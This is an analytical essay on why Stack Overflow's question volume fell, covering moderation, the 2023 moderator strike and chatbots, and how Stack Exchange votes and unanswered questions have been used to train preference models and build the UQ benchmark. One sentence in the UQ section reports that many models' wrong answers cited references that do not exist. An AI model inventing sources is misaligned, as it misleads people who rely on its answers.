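ChatGPT did not cause Stack Overflow's earlier decline, which began in the mid-2010s. In *Friendliness Of Stack Overflow Towards Newbies*, Tickoo, Chauhan and Gupta (2022) described steady growth up to 2013, then a decline, and a revival during the pandemic. They wrote this in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released.

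The most popular explanation for Stack Overflow's decline is that the site treated people badly. *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025), from the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, dates the decline to 2014, when the company made its moderators much more efficient and they began closing more questions, faster. The writer remembers giving up asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. This evidence is only one person's memory and a coincidence of dates, but the company's own leaders had the same worry. *Strange and maddening rules* (2018), a post by co-founder Joel Spolsky on the blog Joel on Software, calls the site's rules an obstacle to people learning to program, and rudeness toward newcomers a bigger one. Three days later, Stack Overflow (2018) admitted that its norms pushed people away. Newcomers got condescending comments and unexplained downvotes, and the site treated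 thanking someone for an answer as noise.

The most quoted figure comes from Jobair, Mohammad and colleagues, who found in *An Empirical Study on Neophytes of Stack Overflow* that 49% of 968 newcomer posts from 2020 ran into obstacles. They picked 300 newcomers at random and read all their posts. Of these, 254 had a negative score, 110 got no response, 64 were closed to new answers and 47 were marked as duplicates, for a total of 475.

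The 49% is probably too high, because the categories overlap. Moderators close duplicates, and closed questions often attract downvotes. If every closed or duplicate post also had a negative score, only 364 posts, or 38%, met an obstacle.

The sample also doesn't reflect the mix of newcomers on the site, because the researchers took equal numbers of people from five bands of reputation. In the sample, 26% of posts had negative scores, but when Jobair and colleagues checked all newcomer posts from 2020, the figure was 9.35%.

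The definition of a newcomer is also a problem, because it covers anyone who joined in the last 45 days and anyone with 50 reputation points or fewer. Someone who joined in 2012 and kept getting downvoted would count as a newcomer, so the definition partly selects for people who were treated badly.

The site-wide figures are better evidence, and they show that newcomers met more hostility than other users. Their posts were about three times as likely to have a negative score (9.35% against 3%) and to be closed (4.54% against 1.57%). But newcomers were not ignored more often. About 18% of their posts got no response, while the study's totals imply nearly 21% for everyone else.

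It is much less clear how many people left because of bad treatment. In a follow-up, *The Ugly Side of Stack Overflow*, Jobair, Mohammad and colleagues (2023) report that regular users were 6.71 times as active as newcomers who had met adverse treatment. They take this as a sign that bad treatment reduces activity. But regular users are more active than newcomers almost by definition. Comparing the badly treated newcomers with newcomers who got a friendly reception would be more informative.

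There is less evidence that the number of questions fell because the archive was already full. *From Asking to Answering* (2020) mentions newcomers' complaints that the easy questions were gone and that many people were ready to answer the rest. It also notes a rising share of unanswered, deleted and moderated questions. That rise would roughly be expected if the simple questions already had answers, but it would also happen if newer users were writing worse questions, which is the study's interpretation.

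Migration to chat groups is the explanation with the least evidence. The Pragmatic Engineer mentions Discord, WhatsApp and Telegram as places where programmers may still help one another, but gives no count of how many do. Private groups are hard to count, so a large migration could have gone unnoticed. But it would have had to speed up sharply that same winter to explain the break.

### The 2023 strike

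The "fire" in *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) is the strike by Stack Exchange's volunteer moderators and contributors in the summer of 2023, though the title sounds like a direct reply to the research on ChatGPT. The researchers analyzed 2,070 messages from the network's site for policy discussions and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. They did not measure how much people posted, so the study cannot be used to estimate what share of the decline was due to AI.

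It does show how badly the company had fallen out with its most committed volunteers. In 2019 the company removed a well-known moderator without warning, and several others resigned in protest. Interviewees described years of vague announcements and decisions made without them. At the end of May 2023, the company told moderators to stop suspending people for posting AI-written answers, and published a different version of the policy from the one it had sent them. A former moderator told the researchers that the same dispute over AI would probably not have led to a strike in 2015, when people still trusted the company.

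The strike began in early June 2023, so it cannot explain the estimates above from Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, whose analysis stops at the end of May, or from Burtch and colleagues, whose analysis stops in March. It does complicate any study whose data run past that date. Kim and colleagues, for example, used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before an event and measures the departure from it. Their data run to November 2023 and include no outside site for comparison. Many strikers deliberately stopped asking, answering and voting, and this method cannot distinguish them from people who had switched to ChatGPT.

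Some of the strikers left for good. The best-known alternative is Codidact, a similar site run as a nonprofit, which began drawing people away after the 2019 dispute but remains small. One interviewee who had helped set up an alternative told Wu and colleagues that communities "don't migrate" but "fragment", which suggests that much of the activity that leaves Stack Overflow does not reappear in one place.

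*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls AI an accelerant rather than the sole cause. That may well be right, but the paper's main example is a mistake. It says Stack Overflow's parent company laid off 28% of its staff in October 2023, "before" the AI trend, but ChatGPT had been out for almost a year by then. Its other example, the closure of the question site Yahoo Answers in 2021, is better because it happened before ChatGPT's release.

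### Why the causes don't add up to 100%

The fall can't be fully divided into a share due to chatbots and a share due to moderation, because the effect of each depended on the other. In 2018 a programmer who got a sneering comment on Stack Overflow often had no better place to ask. In 2023 the same programmer could ask ChatGPT, which, as The Pragmatic Engineer points out, is polite and answers everything. Suppose half of the people who left would have stayed on a friendlier site, even with ChatGPT available, and would also have stayed on the unfriendly site if ChatGPT had not existed. Then both causes were necessary for that half of the loss, and any split of it between them is arbitrary.

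The effects of the archive and the chatbots are also hard to separate. ChatGPT was trained on Stack Overflow's old answers, so in a sense it made a full archive much easier to search. People who once found answers to some of their questions in the archive may now get most of them through ChatGPT, without having to post.

### After May 2023

Posting kept falling after May 2023, at first more slowly, but the four-site comparison no longer works for that period. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tracked posting into the spring of 2024 but did not extend their estimate, because by then users of the comparison sites had access to capable models too. If chatbots cut posting by 80% on Stack Overflow and on every comparison site, a difference-in-differences estimate would show no effect.

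Ibrahim and Zaki found 24% more posts in Reddit's advice communities, relative to hobby ones, over 2024 and 2025 than before ChatGPT. They don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chatbots. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and began putting AI-written summaries above its search results that May, and either could have changed how many people reached Reddit. Still, the result makes a large decline in Reddit's advice communities during those two years unlikely, which is a reason not to assume that chatbots cause large declines on every site where people ask for help.

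For Stack Overflow itself, we are left with a crude projection from earlier trends. The number of new questions fell by about 8% a year between 2016 and 2022. Had that continued, the site would have received about 1,045,000 questions in 2025. If the steeper decline of 2020 to 2022, about 15% a year, had continued instead, it would have received about 817,000. It actually received 108,981, which is 87% to 90% fewer than these projections.

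Stack Overflow received about 2.07 million fewer questions in 2025 than in 2016. Only about 34% to 45% of that drop goes beyond what earlier trends would have produced. The rest had either happened before 2023 or would have happened by 2025 if the earlier decline had continued. These numbers can support either the view that chatbots killed Stack Overflow or the view that it was already dying, depending on whether the decline is measured from 2022 or 2016.

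Chatbots probably caused most of the shortfall since 2022, because no other explanation is both recent enough and large enough. Some of their effect was probably indirect. When fewer people ask questions, some of the people who answer them leave, and those who still ask wait longer for answers. AI also partly caused the strike. But nobody can say whether chatbots account for 60% or 95% of the shortfall, because there is no comparison site that they didn't affect.

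## Which questions and contributors have gone?

There are far fewer hard questions than there used to be, though the remaining questions seem to be harder on average, as the company suggested in October 2026. Losing 99% of new questions would matter less if nearly all the missing ones were beginners' questions that the archive had already answered.

### A larger share of a much smaller total

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 54,600 questions about Python, 30 picked at random from each day between November 2020 and November 2025. A language model sorted them into basic, intermediate and advanced. Before ChatGPT, basic questions made up 33.5% of the total on average. Three years after its release, they made up 6.7%, while advanced questions had risen from 15% to 53.8%.

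Advanced questions grew as a share of all questions, but not in number. The table applies the shares to Cornelißen's monthly totals for the whole site, which fell from 109,120 questions in November 2022 to 4,166 in December 2025.

| Level | Share before ChatGPT | Questions, November 2022 | Share three years later | Questions, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 36,500 | 6.7% | 280 | −99% |
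| Intermediate | 53.3% | 58,200 | 35.1% | 1,460 | −97% |
| Advanced | 15% | 16,400 | 53.8% | 2,240 | −86% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the shares come from Python questions and other languages may have changed less. The published shares also don't add up to exactly 100%. Neither problem changes the conclusion that the number of advanced questions fell. The whole site received 969 questions in September 2026, so even if all of them were advanced, the number fell unless less than 1% of the questions in November 2022 were advanced.

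Four trained people first graded 324 questions by hand, and all four agreed on only 124 of them. Han and colleagues checked the model's grades against those 124, which are presumably the clear cases. The check is therefore weak evidence of how well the model grades the questions the four graders disagreed on, which made up more than 60% of the sample.

As a second measure, the researchers counted the branches and loops in the code that people posted. Across 13 languages, this complexity score ended up about 4.9% above its earlier trend, a very small rise compared with the more than threefold increase in the share of advanced questions. The two measures can differ because a hard question can contain simple code, and people often cut their code down to the few lines that show the fault. Still, the evidence that questions got harder looks stronger than the evidence for how much harder they got.

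Other researchers found the same trend with different methods. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (Helic and Santos, 2025) found that questions became more complex after ChatGPT. Xue and colleagues found that there were fewer questions, but that they were more complex and better on average, according to Simon Business School's *Jinyang Zheng co-authors paper in Information Systems Research*. Neha Sharma of the Wharton School found that many routine questions appear to have moved to AI tools, while more novel problems still needed people, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

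The questions also shifted from common topics toward rare ones. Han and colleagues divided the Python questions into 50 topics and compared the ten most common before ChatGPT with the ten rarest. The common topics, such as loops and simple web scraping, started with about 35% of all questions and lost share, while the rare ones, such as testing tools and specialized databases, started with about 8% and gained. The researchers found no similar shift when they ran the same comparison on 2019 to 2022. They needed that comparison because the most common topics in one period tend to lose share in the next, so some of the change could have happened without any chatbot.

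The number of questions fell in all 30 programming languages that Han and colleagues examined, and overall ended about 80% below the earlier trend. The less common languages lost questions more slowly, so their share of the total rose even as their question numbers fell.

The researchers also conclude that the loss of easy questions was almost entirely in subjects with plenty of existing material, but this is less convincing. After ChatGPT, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points among the most common fifth of tags, which was statistically significant, and by a similar 0.11 points among the rarest fifth, which was not. The rarest tags account for only about 0.2% of all tag use, so any estimate for them will be noisy and can't show that easy questions about rare subjects survived.

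For a developer collecting training data, the lost basic questions are probably the easiest to do without, because the archive is full of them. New ones would still be useful, since beginners misunderstand new software in new ways. The drop in advanced questions matters more, because existing answers help least with these questions and people are most likely to disagree about the right answer.

### What happened to the regular askers and answerers

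Kim and colleagues tracked people rather than questions. They sorted 926,739 users into groups based on their posts in the year before ChatGPT. They labeled about 95% "low-activity" because these users had posted fewer than ten times. Of the rest, 11,324 were "consumers," whose posts were at least 80% questions, and 20,650 were "producers," whose posts were at least 80% answers. The remaining 11,383 posted a substantial share of both.

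The researchers then tracked each group for another year with an interrupted time series. For a single group, the model is

average in week t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × After + β₃ × (weeks since release)

"After" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 from then on. The first two terms extend the trend from before the release. The coefficient β₂ measures any jump at the release, and β₃ the change in slope afterward.

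Consumers started at about 1.6 questions and 1.1 answers per person a week. At the release, their questions fell by 0.05 and their answers rose by 0.18. Producers started at about 3.8 answers per person a week. This fell by 0.22 at the release, and the weekly trend then worsened by 0.013. The share of answers that askers accepted fell by 2 percentage points for consumers, who had started at 34%, and rose by 2.3 points for producers, who had started at 40%.

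Kim and colleagues describe this as consumers shifting from asking to answering, but their weekly averages may hide people who stopped posting altogether. Low-activity users, defined as those who posted fewer than ten times, start at 1.08 questions a week in the model, or 56 a year. The averages can therefore only cover people who posted that week, so anyone who stops posting drops out of the average without lowering it.

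The number of consumers who answered any questions fell from 7,308 in the year before ChatGPT to 3,413 in the year after. The researchers give the average number of answers for those who stopped, those who carried on and those who started. If these are yearly figures, as they appear to be, consumers wrote about 16,000 answers in the first year and 9,100 in the second, a fall of 43%. The average per consumer rose mostly because occasional answerers left, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

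The way Kim and colleagues chose the groups could also distort their results. Someone who asked nine questions and answered one may have had an unusual year, and their mix will tend to move back toward normal the next year. A group picked for answering very little will therefore tend to answer more, and a group picked for answering a lot will tend to answer less, with or without ChatGPT. Because the sorting period ended on the day of ChatGPT's release, this effect would appear as a break at exactly that date. Kim and colleagues got similar results with other thresholds for the groups, but changing the thresholds doesn't remove the effect. Running the same analysis around an earlier date, such as one in 2019, would show how large it is.

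This is less likely to affect the acceptance figures, because acceptance was not used in the sorting. They suggest that the established answerers who remained were doing at least as well as before. But they gave fewer answers, and some of the improvement may come from weaker answerers leaving.

Established answerers also seem to be a good source of questions about new things. After ChatGPT's release, 3.3% of producers' questions carried a tag that hadn't existed before, against 1.9% of consumers' questions. This comparison can't show an increase, because nobody could have used the new tags earlier, although Kim and colleagues say that producers "increasingly" asked about novel topics. The rate for low-activity users was 2.4%, but there were so many of these users that they may well have asked most of the questions about new topics.

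### How many of the remaining answers did people write?

A developer who collects recent Stack Overflow answers as examples of human judgment will want to know whether people wrote them. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, answer 54,575 of the site's questions, then scored the users' answers for similarity in meaning to the model's. The average similarity score for consumers' answers was 0.562 at the start of the study and jumped by 0.018 at ChatGPT's release, while the score for producers' answers barely changed.

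This fits the idea that some consumers were pasting in chatbot answers or using a chatbot to draft their own. But producers' answers already scored about 0.618 a year before ChatGPT came out, higher than consumers' answers scored just after the release, so a high score can evidently mean that an answer is good and complete. In one of the closest matches, someone asked what "NC" stands for in the name of a Windows message. Both the user and GPT-3.5 explained that it means "non-client" and refers to parts of a window such as the title bar, menu bar and border, and any correct answer would probably have said much the same.

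The jump allows a rough estimate of how many answers were pasted from a chatbot. If pasted answers scored 0.8 on average, which is a guess, and all other answers stayed at 0.562, then pasting in 0.018 / (0.8 − 0.562), or about 8%, of consumers' answers would account for the whole jump. More than 8% could have had some help, because chatbot answers that people rewrote would raise the average less. The estimate covers only consumers in the first year. No similar estimate exists for 2026, when assistants write much better code and many more people use them.

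Kim and colleagues suggest that mistakes in AI-assisted answers may explain why askers accepted fewer of the consumers' answers, but their results for low-activity users count against this. Those users' answers moved toward GPT-3.5's by almost the same amount, 0.017, yet the share that askers accepted rose by about 5 percentage points. A closer resemblance to a chatbot's answers is therefore not enough to explain the drop for consumers.

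Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written answers was still in force in early 2026, according to Futurism's *Stack Underflow*. Han and colleagues rely on the ban to treat posts from after ChatGPT's release as human work, though they admit that enforcement was imperfect. That assumption seems generous, since the company ordered moderators in 2023 to stop suspending people over such answers. Research summarized by the Warrington College of Business found that AI helped users write more answers, and more readable ones, but that heavy reliance on it reduced participation. Some contributors evidently kept using AI despite the ban.

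*Unraveling the Impact* found fewer questions, fewer answers and apparently fewer first-time contributors after the ban took effect. The ban came only five days after ChatGPT's release, so a study that looks for a break in weekly data can hardly separate the effects of the two.

Most of the archive is safe from this doubt. Judging by the yearly totals, users have posted about 1.3 million of its roughly 24 million questions since the start of 2023, or about one in twenty. The rest predate ChatGPT, apart from later edits and late answers. But anyone who wants human explanations of software released since then has to use the newer, doubtful posts.

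### Did the newcomers leave, or the experts?

The first studies differ on which users cut back most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell by similar amounts among more and less experienced users in ChatGPT's first six months. Burtch and colleagues, whose data stop two months earlier, found that the decline was mainly among newer users.

Equal falls in posting don't show that beginners and experts were equally keen on ChatGPT. Beginners mostly ask and experts mostly answer, so experts have less to answer when beginners stop asking. Suppose 1,000 questions get 1,370 answers, about the ratio in the two years that Kim and colleagues studied. If beginners take 200 of those questions to a chatbot, the remaining 800 will get roughly 1,100 answers. Questions and answers have both fallen by a fifth, although no expert has lost interest or switched to something else.

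Six months was also too short for the mix of questions to change much. At the average pace implied by Han and colleagues' figures, the share of advanced questions would have risen by only about 6 percentage points in that time, which would be easy to miss when the total was falling so quickly.

Two studies from 2026 that follow people for longer or in more detail seem to disagree. In one, Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), Ching found that less established users tended to leave first, but high-reputation users then left at a growing rate, which steadily closed the gap between the two groups.

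Junlei Du and colleagues, by contrast, studied other Stack Exchange sites using data from 2016 to 2025 and found newcomers disappearing while regulars mostly stayed. According to SmarterArticles, the share of newcomers still active a year later fell by nearly half only on the sites about artificial intelligence and data science, from 11.5% to 6.0%. It fell from 12.7% to 9.7% on the statistics, physics and chemistry sites, and from 6.9% to 5.1% on the cooking and travel sites.

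Du and colleagues see a gradient, with larger losses in retention where a machine can more easily produce the knowledge. The losses follow that pattern when measured in percentage points (5.5, 3.0 and 1.8). Relative to their starting levels, however, retention fell by 26% on the cooking and travel sites and 24% on the science sites. The code-heavy sites stand out, but there is no clear gradient among the others.

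Much of the apparent conflict with Ching arises because one study counts the people who stay and the other counts those who leave. The next table shows both groups for the artificial intelligence and data science sites. Regulars are people with at least ten recorded interactions.

| Group | Stayed, before | Stayed, after | Left, before | Left, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 11.5% | 6.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |
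| Regulars | 57.7% | 54.1% | 42.3% | 45.9% |

The share of newcomers who stayed fell by 48%, compared with 6% for regulars, but the departure rate rose by about 6% for newcomers and 9% for regulars. Nearly all newcomers had always left, so their departure rate could not rise much. The same limit could partly explain Ching's finding that only experts' departures sped up.

The change among regulars was also not statistically significant, so Du and colleagues cannot tell whether regulars were leaving slightly faster or at the same rate as before. Such small sites may have too few regulars to show the difference. Reputation is also a different measure, since someone can interact ten times in a week without earning much of it. The two studies are compatible if newcomers stopped settling in and the most established people began to leave somewhat faster.

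Ching attributes the experts' departures to "signal compression". When anybody can produce an expert-looking answer with AI, real expertise stands out less, and people who spent years acquiring it have less reason to show it. This is plausible, but a record of departures doesn't include the reasons for them. Experts also had fewer questions to answer, and the remaining ones took more work. Wu and colleagues found in their interviews about the 2023 strike that some left because of the company's conduct. The higher acceptance rate for established answerers doesn't fit Ching's account very well, since askers could apparently still recognize a good answer, or at least a familiar name.

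InfrastructureNews presents experts as the people most likely to withdraw, which overstates the result it describes. A closing gap means that experts' departure rate was still lower than everyone else's but getting closer to it.

Few newcomers now stay long enough to replace the regulars who leave. Of every 1,000 newcomers to the two code-heavy sites, about 60 are still active a year later, down from about 115. If arrivals also fell by 80%, in line with the fall in total activity that Du and colleagues measured on those sites since 2020, those 1,000 newcomers would become 200, and about 12 would still be active a year later. On the Data Science site, the connected core of users who answered one another shrank from 70 people in 2019 to four in 2024.

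## How have answers and votes from these sites been used to train and test models?

Developers were training language models on Stack Exchange text well before ChatGPT appeared. The Pile, a public collection of training text that the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, included Stack Exchange threads, as did the training data for LLaMA, a model Meta released in February 2023. Han and colleagues call the network a core component of both, although its share of the text was small (2% in LLaMA's case). Meta also sorted the answers to each question from highest to lowest score, so votes already had some influence on the training text.

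The leading developers have since stopped publishing what they train on. Evidence about recent practice therefore comes mostly from smaller models with open records.

### Recent training text

Some recent collections still list Stack Exchange as a source. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its Stack Exchange portion comes from the network's data dumps, with questions and answers in their original order and comments converted to plain text. Keeping the comments is sensible because many corrections never make it into the answers.

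According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI first trained its open model OLMo 2 on web pages, code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopedias. It then added Stack Exchange threads, instruction data and curated mathematics in "mid-training", a shorter stage that uses more carefully chosen text. This suggests that the developers valued the threads more as examples of questions with useful answers than as a large supply of text.

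*OPEN-1B* (2026) lists four sources for a newer model: two filtered web collections, a code collection and a mathematics collection. Stack Exchange is not among them, but about 80% of the 450 billion tokens (word fragments) come from the web, where Stack Overflow's pages have always been public, so the data probably includes some of its threads. Despite their names, "The Stack" and "StackEdu" are collections of program code, not parts of Stack Exchange. StackEdu makes up 10% of the mid-training mix in *Olmo 3* (2025).

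At least another 19% of that mix is synthetic mathematics text, written by models. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a similar trend in a much larger model. About 70% of its 12.5 trillion training tokens came from collections that Nvidia published, and the developers raised the share of synthetic questions and answers as training went on. Developers can now generate text in question-and-answer form, so they have less need of Stack Exchange to teach a model the format.

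Reddit also appears in some training mixes, and it supplied 11.9% of the text for the small research models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026). None of these lists shows how much a model gained from either site. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the threads.

### Turning votes into comparisons

Training a preference model requires human comparisons, and careful ones are expensive. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried training preference models first on millions of free public judgments, including votes from question-and-answer sites, and then on a small set of comparisons made for the purpose.

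They began by giving every Stack Exchange answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote total got a score of −1. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the votes adds about one point, so going from 3 votes to 7 adds as much as going from 127 to 255. For each question, the researchers then picked two answers with different scores and labeled the higher-scoring one "better". They skipped questions that had no such pair. This produced 5.8 million training pairs.

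The Berlin thread about time zones, the invented example from earlier, would not be among them because its two answers tie. The accepted answer had 14 votes, and log₂(15) is 3.9, which rounds to 4. Acceptance adds 1 point, for a score of 5. The other answer had 41 votes, and log₂(42) is 5.4, which also rounds to 5. Four more votes would have put the second answer ahead, and eight more would have put the accepted answer ahead. Acceptance adds about as much to an answer's score as doubling its votes, so a thread where the asker and the voters disagree can easily produce no data.

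Askell and colleagues took about 70% of their comparison pairs from Stack Exchange. They added 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, counting the one with more upvotes as better. They used only communities they considered good and left out one, where people judge each other's conduct, because it overlapped with one of their tests. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, each comparing a passage before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism.

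Training tries to reduce the following loss, averaged over many pairs, where r is the preference model's score for an answer:

loss = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

This loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula again. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the voters' choice. The next table shows the loss for different leads (r_good − r_bad).

| Lead of the better answer | Probability given to the voters' choice | Loss | Relative size of the correction |
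|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

If the model scores the better answer 1 and the worse one 2, the lead is −1, and training raises the first score and lowers the second. This adjustment is about six times as strong as it would be if the better answer were two points ahead, so most of the learning comes from pairs that the model still gets wrong.

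### From ranked pairs to good-or-bad labels

The researchers then turned each ranked pair of answers, A and B, into two comparisons. Each one compares an answer with itself, once with the word "good" in front of it and once with the word "bad". If A was the better answer, the model should score A higher with "good" than with "bad", and B higher with "bad" than with "good".

Suppose the model gives these scores, which are invented:

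| Answer | Score with "good" | Score with "bad" | Lead of the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (better) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| B (worse) | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The model already correctly labels A as good but wrongly labels B as good too. The average loss is 0.55, and nearly all of it comes from B. Training will mainly lower the score for "good" in front of B and raise the score for "bad".

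Preference models trained on the rewritten pairs were more accurate in later tasks than models trained on the ranked ones. The advantage was about 5 percentage points when the later task supplied 500 pairs, and 2 points when it supplied 5,000. This surprised some of the researchers. Their explanation is that a model trained on ranked pairs learns a rigid ordering and has to unlearn it when the next task orders things differently, while a simple good-or-bad judgment is easier to adapt.

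The researchers tested the idea on 676 two-letter symbols with an arbitrary ranking. Some preference models first learned a scrambled version of the ranking, then the true one. The more scrambled the first version, the more examples these models needed afterward, and beyond a certain point they did worse than a model with no first stage. A model that first learned only which symbols were in the top half did about as well as one that first learned a moderately scrambled ranking. Training first on good-or-bad labels is therefore a compromise for a developer who does not know how closely the public votes will match the final task.

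### Did the votes help?

The main result was that public judgments reduced the number of purpose-made comparisons a preference model needed, even when the two had little in common. The later tasks included choosing between summaries that trained workers had ranked, picking the most sensible continuation of an everyday event, and making several kinds of ethical judgment. With 500 purpose-made comparisons, models above roughly a billion parameters clearly benefited, and smaller ones did not seem to. The gain was smaller with 5,000, so votes were worth less to developers who could afford thousands of these expensive comparisons.

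These tests measured how often a preference model picked the better of two texts, not whether an assistant trained with that model behaved better.

Three other experiments by Askell and colleagues help show what the votes contributed. In the first, a preference model initially trained only on comparisons of Reddit comments did worse on later tasks than one that skipped this stage. The stage helped reliably only when the model was also trained to predict the text of the better comment. The researchers suspect that a model trained on comparisons alone learns shortcuts, such as judging a comment by its length.

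In the second, they kept the comment that votes had favored in each Reddit pair and replaced the other with text from a language model. This worked better than the original pairs on the task about everyday events, and somewhat better on the summaries, perhaps because both tasks contain machine-written text.

The third was about code, where automatic tests decide what is correct. Learning from pairs of working and broken programs was hardly better than imitating the working ones. Comparisons helped much more when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. This suggests that votes on explanations and advice are more useful than votes on whether code runs.

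Stack Exchange threads have also been used without their votes. Askell and colleagues wrote a 4,600-word prompt of sample conversations that made a model more helpful, then trained the model to behave the same way without the prompt. Half of the text they used for this training was general text, and half was Stack Exchange questions and answers. They labeled the answers as an assistant's replies so that the threads resembled conversations with one.

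### What votes measure besides quality

Comparing answers within a thread keeps popular subjects from counting for more just because they attract more votes. A question with a million readers and a question with a hundred can each supply one pair of answers. But answers in the same thread can also have very different audiences.

Suppose two answers each get upvotes from 2% of their readers. The first was posted within minutes of the question and has had 2,000 readers, while the second was posted a year later and has had 500. They get 40 and 10 votes, which convert to scores of 5 and 3, so the preference model is trained to rate the first answer higher even though readers liked both equally. Even if 4% of readers upvoted the second answer, its 20 votes would give it a score of 4, still below the first. The site also shows high-scoring answers near the top, which brings an early leader more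 readers.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a public set of about 385,000 comparisons from Reddit, accounts for the head start by including a pair of comments only if the one with the higher score was posted later. That comment had less time to collect votes, so its higher score cannot be the result of being first. This rule would exclude the pair in the example above but keep the Berlin thread, where the answer with 41 votes came an hour after the one with 14.

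The formula that Askell and colleagues used therefore discards that thread. Under the Stanford rule, a preference model learns from it to favor the second answer, while a developer who trusted the asker would train the model to favor the first. Since the same thread can lead to all three results, it seems misleading to speak of "the human preference" that votes record.

The Stanford rule does not correct for votes that an answer gets because its writer is well known or because it is easy to follow. Stack Overflow shows each writer's reputation beside the answer, so a well-known expert may get votes for the name. Many readers can see that a short fix looks right, but few can tell whether a subtle one is correct. Votes also remain after an answer becomes outdated. The accepted answer in the Berlin thread kept its 14 votes when Python's developers began to discourage the function it recommended.

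Random errors, such as a few people clicking the wrong button, mostly cancel out over millions of pairs, but a consistent bias, such as one toward long answers, does not. A final stage of deliberate comparisons can correct some of this bias, which is a reason to use votes only as a first stage, as Askell and colleagues did. It is hard to tell how large each bias is from vote totals alone. To measure it properly, a site would have to show answers in random order and hide the writers' names.

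### Do developers still train on votes?

There is little public sign that developers still train models on votes from these sites. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) lists the preference data behind several open models, including OLMo 2. None of the datasets is named after Stack Exchange or Reddit, but this is weak evidence because several have names like "preference mix" and could contain votes from anywhere. Lambert's point that preference data works best when it compares the model's own answers is another reason to expect that developers use votes less now.

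It is even less clear how the largest companies use this data. Han and colleagues mention that OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow in 2024 to bring its knowledge into GPT models, but a content deal does not show whether OpenAI trains on the vote scores.

### Testing models on questions nobody answered

Researchers have also used votes to choose test questions. Most tests for AI work like exams, with known answers, and now quickly become too easy for models. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions and accepted only those that at most three of five current models could answer. By September 2026, models had solved all but one.

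In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions without known answers. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and narrowed them down in three steps.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Unanswered questions on 80 sites | about 3,000,000 |
| After rules about age, views and votes | 33,916 |
| After screening by AI models | 7,685 |
| After human review | 500 |

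The rules removed most of the questions. To pass, a question had to be at least two years old and have no answers. It also needed a minimum of 200 to 2,000 views and 5 to 75 net upvotes, depending on the site, and had to rank in the top tenth of that site's unanswered questions.

In the second step, one model tried to answer each question and another judged the result. Each question had to be clear, solvable in principle, and objective enough for someone to check an answer. The researchers dropped a question if the second model estimated the attempt's chance of being right at above 40%, or experts' chance of solving it at above 70%. Human reviewers made the final choice, but for many sites they simply took the top unanswered questions.

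Popularity is less of a problem with unanswered questions than in training a preference model, because the researchers do not need the votes to identify what is true. Many votes on an unanswered question mean that people wanted the answer, and many views make it more likely that someone able to solve it looked and gave up.

Of the 500 questions, 395 are about science, including mathematics. The rest are more varied. One asks what specification language IBM used internally in the 1980s, and another asks for the title of a half-remembered book with an X-shaped alien the size of a continent.

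### Checking answers without an answer key

Since nobody knew the correct answers, Nie and colleagues built an AI "validator" to discard bad answers. A model first reads only the answer, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the real question. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and then judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each check runs three times, and an answer must pass every time.

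They tested versions of the validator on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. The best version required two different models to approve an answer, and 40% of the answers it passed were correct. The published percentages imply that 65 of the 500 answers in the trial were correct, and that the validator passed 16 of these along with 24 wrong ones. Its overall accuracy was 85.4%, slightly below the 87% that a validator would have scored by rejecting every answer.

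The validator still saves reviewers time. Without it, about one in eight of the answers they read would be correct; with it, two in five would be. But it cannot determine which model is best. Simpler validators overrated models from their own company, and each of four models ranked first under at least one validator. Nie and colleagues therefore left the final judgment to human experts and set up a public website where they could submit their assessments.

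When the test came out in August 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro had the best result, with 75 answers (15%) passing the validator. Across all the models, at least one answer passed for 144 questions. People checked 91 of those questions and confirmed correct answers to only ten. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist.

If the other 53 questions had the same success rate, they would add about six, for a total of 16, or 3% of the test. The true number may well be higher, because showing that an answer is wrong is easier than showing that it is right, so the unchecked answers are probably correct more often than the checked ones. The validator also rejected three quarters of the correct answers in its trial, and nobody reviews rejected answers. The 15% could therefore be above or below the share that o3-pro solved.

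### How many have models solved now?

The official count was still ten in June 2026, according to UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*. GPT-5 had passed the validator on 88 questions, more than o3-pro, but people had not confirmed any of its answers. No newer model from a leading company was on the list. UQ's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a page of that model's answers, still marked an answer from August 2025 as needing human verification. The count seems to have stopped because people stopped checking answers, so it does not show what current models can do.

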